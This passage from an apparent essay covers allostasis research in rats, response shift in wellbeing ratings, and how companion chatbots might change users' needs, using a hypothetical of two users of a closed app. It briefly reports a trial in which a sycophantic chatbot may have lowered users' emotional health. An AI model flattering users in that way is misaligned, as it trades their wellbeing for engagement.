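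A dip in mood follows each pleasure, and the dips add up if the pleasure recurs too soon, as in the theory that Henry and co-authors use. With repeated drug use, the pleasure also weakens while the dip grows. According to *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, people first take the drug to "feel high" and later to "feel normal". Koob attributes the change to a less responsive reward system and more active stress systems.

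In the central experiment, rats could give themselves cocaine for either one hour or six hours a day. The researchers also let them trigger mild electrical stimulation of the brain's reward pathway and measured their reward threshold, roughly the weakest stimulation a rat will work for. A higher threshold means the rat gets less reward from the same stimulation.

Neither the threshold nor cocaine intake rose in the rats with one hour of access. In the rats with six hours, the threshold rose over successive sessions, and intake rose after it. Their threshold did not return to its starting level before the next session began, so it moved further from normal each day. In related tests, rats whose intake had escalated took almost twice as much cocaine as the one-hour rats at every dose.

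Koob argues that rising thresholds point to a shortage of reward, which the animal tries to make up by taking more of the drug. The order of events helps to rule out some researchers' view that animals take more because repeated use makes the drug more rewarding. Drugs that block CRF, a chemical involved in the brain's response to stress, prevented the extra cocaine use in rats with long access. Thresholds and intake also rose together for heroin and methamphetamine.

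These results support the mechanism in the drift model, in which supply raises need, which then raises demand. They also suggest that the model is too simple, because it predicts a small rise for the one-hour rats and the experiment found none. Those rats may have recovered fully between sessions. If people recover from conversations in the same way, the length of each session and the gap between sessions could matter as much as the total conversation time.

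Breaks don't always help, though. Rats with access to nicotine for 21 hours at a time increased their intake when they had a day or two off between sessions, but not when they had access every day. A designer who added days off to a companion app would need to check whether users came back wanting more.

We can't tell from the experiments how large any effect would be for media or chatbots. *The dark side of emotion* (Koob, 2015) describes the burst of dopamine from addictive drugs as "supra-physiological", meaning beyond the body's normal range. Cocaine acts directly on dopamine cells, while a conversation affects the brain only through what the user reads or hears. Rats also can't report whether they need more of a drug to live well or only want it more. No published study appears to have tracked anything like a reward threshold in people over months of chatbot use.

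### When the yardstick moves

With people, researchers mostly have to rely on ratings, and the meaning of a rating can change. Response shift is a change in how someone uses a wellbeing scale rather than in their wellbeing. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways it can arise.

In recalibration, the person's standard changes. Someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after learning from a kidney stone what severe pain feels like. Priorities can also change. Someone who has lost movement in a car crash may start to judge their life more by their relationships and less by their physical abilities. A person's concept of what they are rating can change too. After depression, they may count exhaustion as part of their mental health, though they used to think of it as physical.

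The term comes from a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet interviews suggested the programme had done them good. The researchers suspected that participants were now judging themselves by a different standard. They proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their present state and then immediately re-rate how they were before. People should judge both by the same standard, so the difference between the two ratings should measure change better.

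*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rated his pain at 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards, an improvement of 3 points. Looking back, he decided that the first rating should have been 6. By his current standard, he had improved by only 1 point.

Response shift is common but usually modest. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 studies in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*. They found response shift in 130 of the studies, but in only 16.3% of the 4,868 individual effects tested. Most median estimates of recalibration were between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and the medians for changed priorities or meanings rarely exceeded 0.15.

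Even a modest shift in the standard people use to rate their wellbeing could hide the effects that matter here. In the month-long trial of friendlier chatbots, personal conversations lowered emotional health by only 0.06 standard deviations compared with political ones. Random assignment cancels out shifts that affect both groups equally, but not shifts caused by the chatbot itself, which the sycophantic chatbot may have produced.

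*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis* argues that panel studies may overestimate adaptation because of response shift. It examined plots of people's life satisfaction over ten years for a change followed by a return. Only 147 of the 1,127 people with enough ups and downs showed this pattern, even under a deliberately loose test. If panel studies do overestimate adaptation, needs may drift less than the data suggest. Suppose 80% of a loss seems to disappear, but the person has recovered only 50% and the rest reflects a change in how they use the scale. The ratio a/k is then 1 instead of 4, and a bias of 5 moves the need by 5 units instead of 20.

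### Two people who both say 75

Suppose a companion app closes. Two of its users, Maya and Tom, rated their lives 75 out of 100 beforehand, and both give the same rating a year later. Maya has adapted fully and is as well off as she was before. Tom is worse off, and by his old standard his life is now a 60. But he expects less, so he rates any kind of life 15 points higher than he used to.

The table shows how they would answer some further questions, assuming that both remember the past accurately and that the scale allows answers above 100.

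| Question a year later | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| How is your life now? | 75 | 75 |
| How was your life before the app closed? | 75 | 90 |
| Where would you now put the best life you described last year? | 100 | 115 |
| Where would you now put the worst life you described last year? | 0 | 15 |
| How would you rate this stranger's life, which you rated at 50 last year? | 50 | 65 |

The then-test, which is the second question, distinguishes Tom from Maya. By their present standards, Tom's life has become 15 points worse, while Maya's hasn't changed. But the answers depend on memory, and Vanier and colleagues warn that people may infer their past state from their present one and a belief about how much they have changed. If Maya assumes that losing the app must have hurt her, she might rate her earlier life at 90. If Tom assumes that he is much the same as ever, he will say 75. The then-test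 would then wrongly show a decline for Maya and no change for Tom.

The questions about the best and worst lives are safer, because researchers can show people their own written descriptions from the year before. Tom's answers put the bottom of his old scale at 15 on his new one and the top at 115, so his original 75 now equals 90. If his then-test agrees with this, the most likely explanation is that his scale changed. *Item response theory and factor analysis* compared the then-test with two statistical methods in women with breast cancer and found that the three methods mostly agreed about recalibration.

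If Tom's rating of a stranger's life changes, his yardstick may have moved or his priorities may have changed. Sawatzky and colleagues treat a changed rating of a fixed description as evidence of changed priorities. To help tell the two apart, researchers could ask him about several different lives. If he rates all of them 15 points higher than before, his yardstick has probably moved. If he gives higher ratings only to the lives of people who live alone, he may have come to care less about company. Researchers could also ask him to name the areas of life that matter most to him and divide 100 points among them, then repeat the exercise a year later.

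Interviews can reveal what people compare themselves with. *Response shifting*, a review of interview research, reports a study of cancer patients in which the point of comparison changed in 152 of 342 pairs of answers. At first, most patients compared themselves with their condition before the cancer. Tom might similarly have switched from comparing his life with the year before the app closed to comparing it with the month after.

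*Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 2008) recommends adding reports of how people feel at particular moments. Researchers can prompt people at random times, or ask them to go through the previous day episode by episode. A patient may say their quality of life is very good despite chemotherapy and also report feeling lousy yesterday. If Tom's overall rating stays at 75 but he now feels low most evenings, the 75 is misleading. People can recalibrate momentary ratings too, so it would help to record things that don't depend on a scale, such as how long Tom sleeps.

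Even if all these checks show that Maya is as well as before, they don't show whether her need for company has changed. She may have found friends who replaced everything the app gave her, or she may have learned to need less. To find out, researchers would have to record how much company she gets now, then vary it for several weeks to find the level at which she feels best. If that level is 42 units and was 50 a year earlier, her need has fallen although her wellbeing has not.
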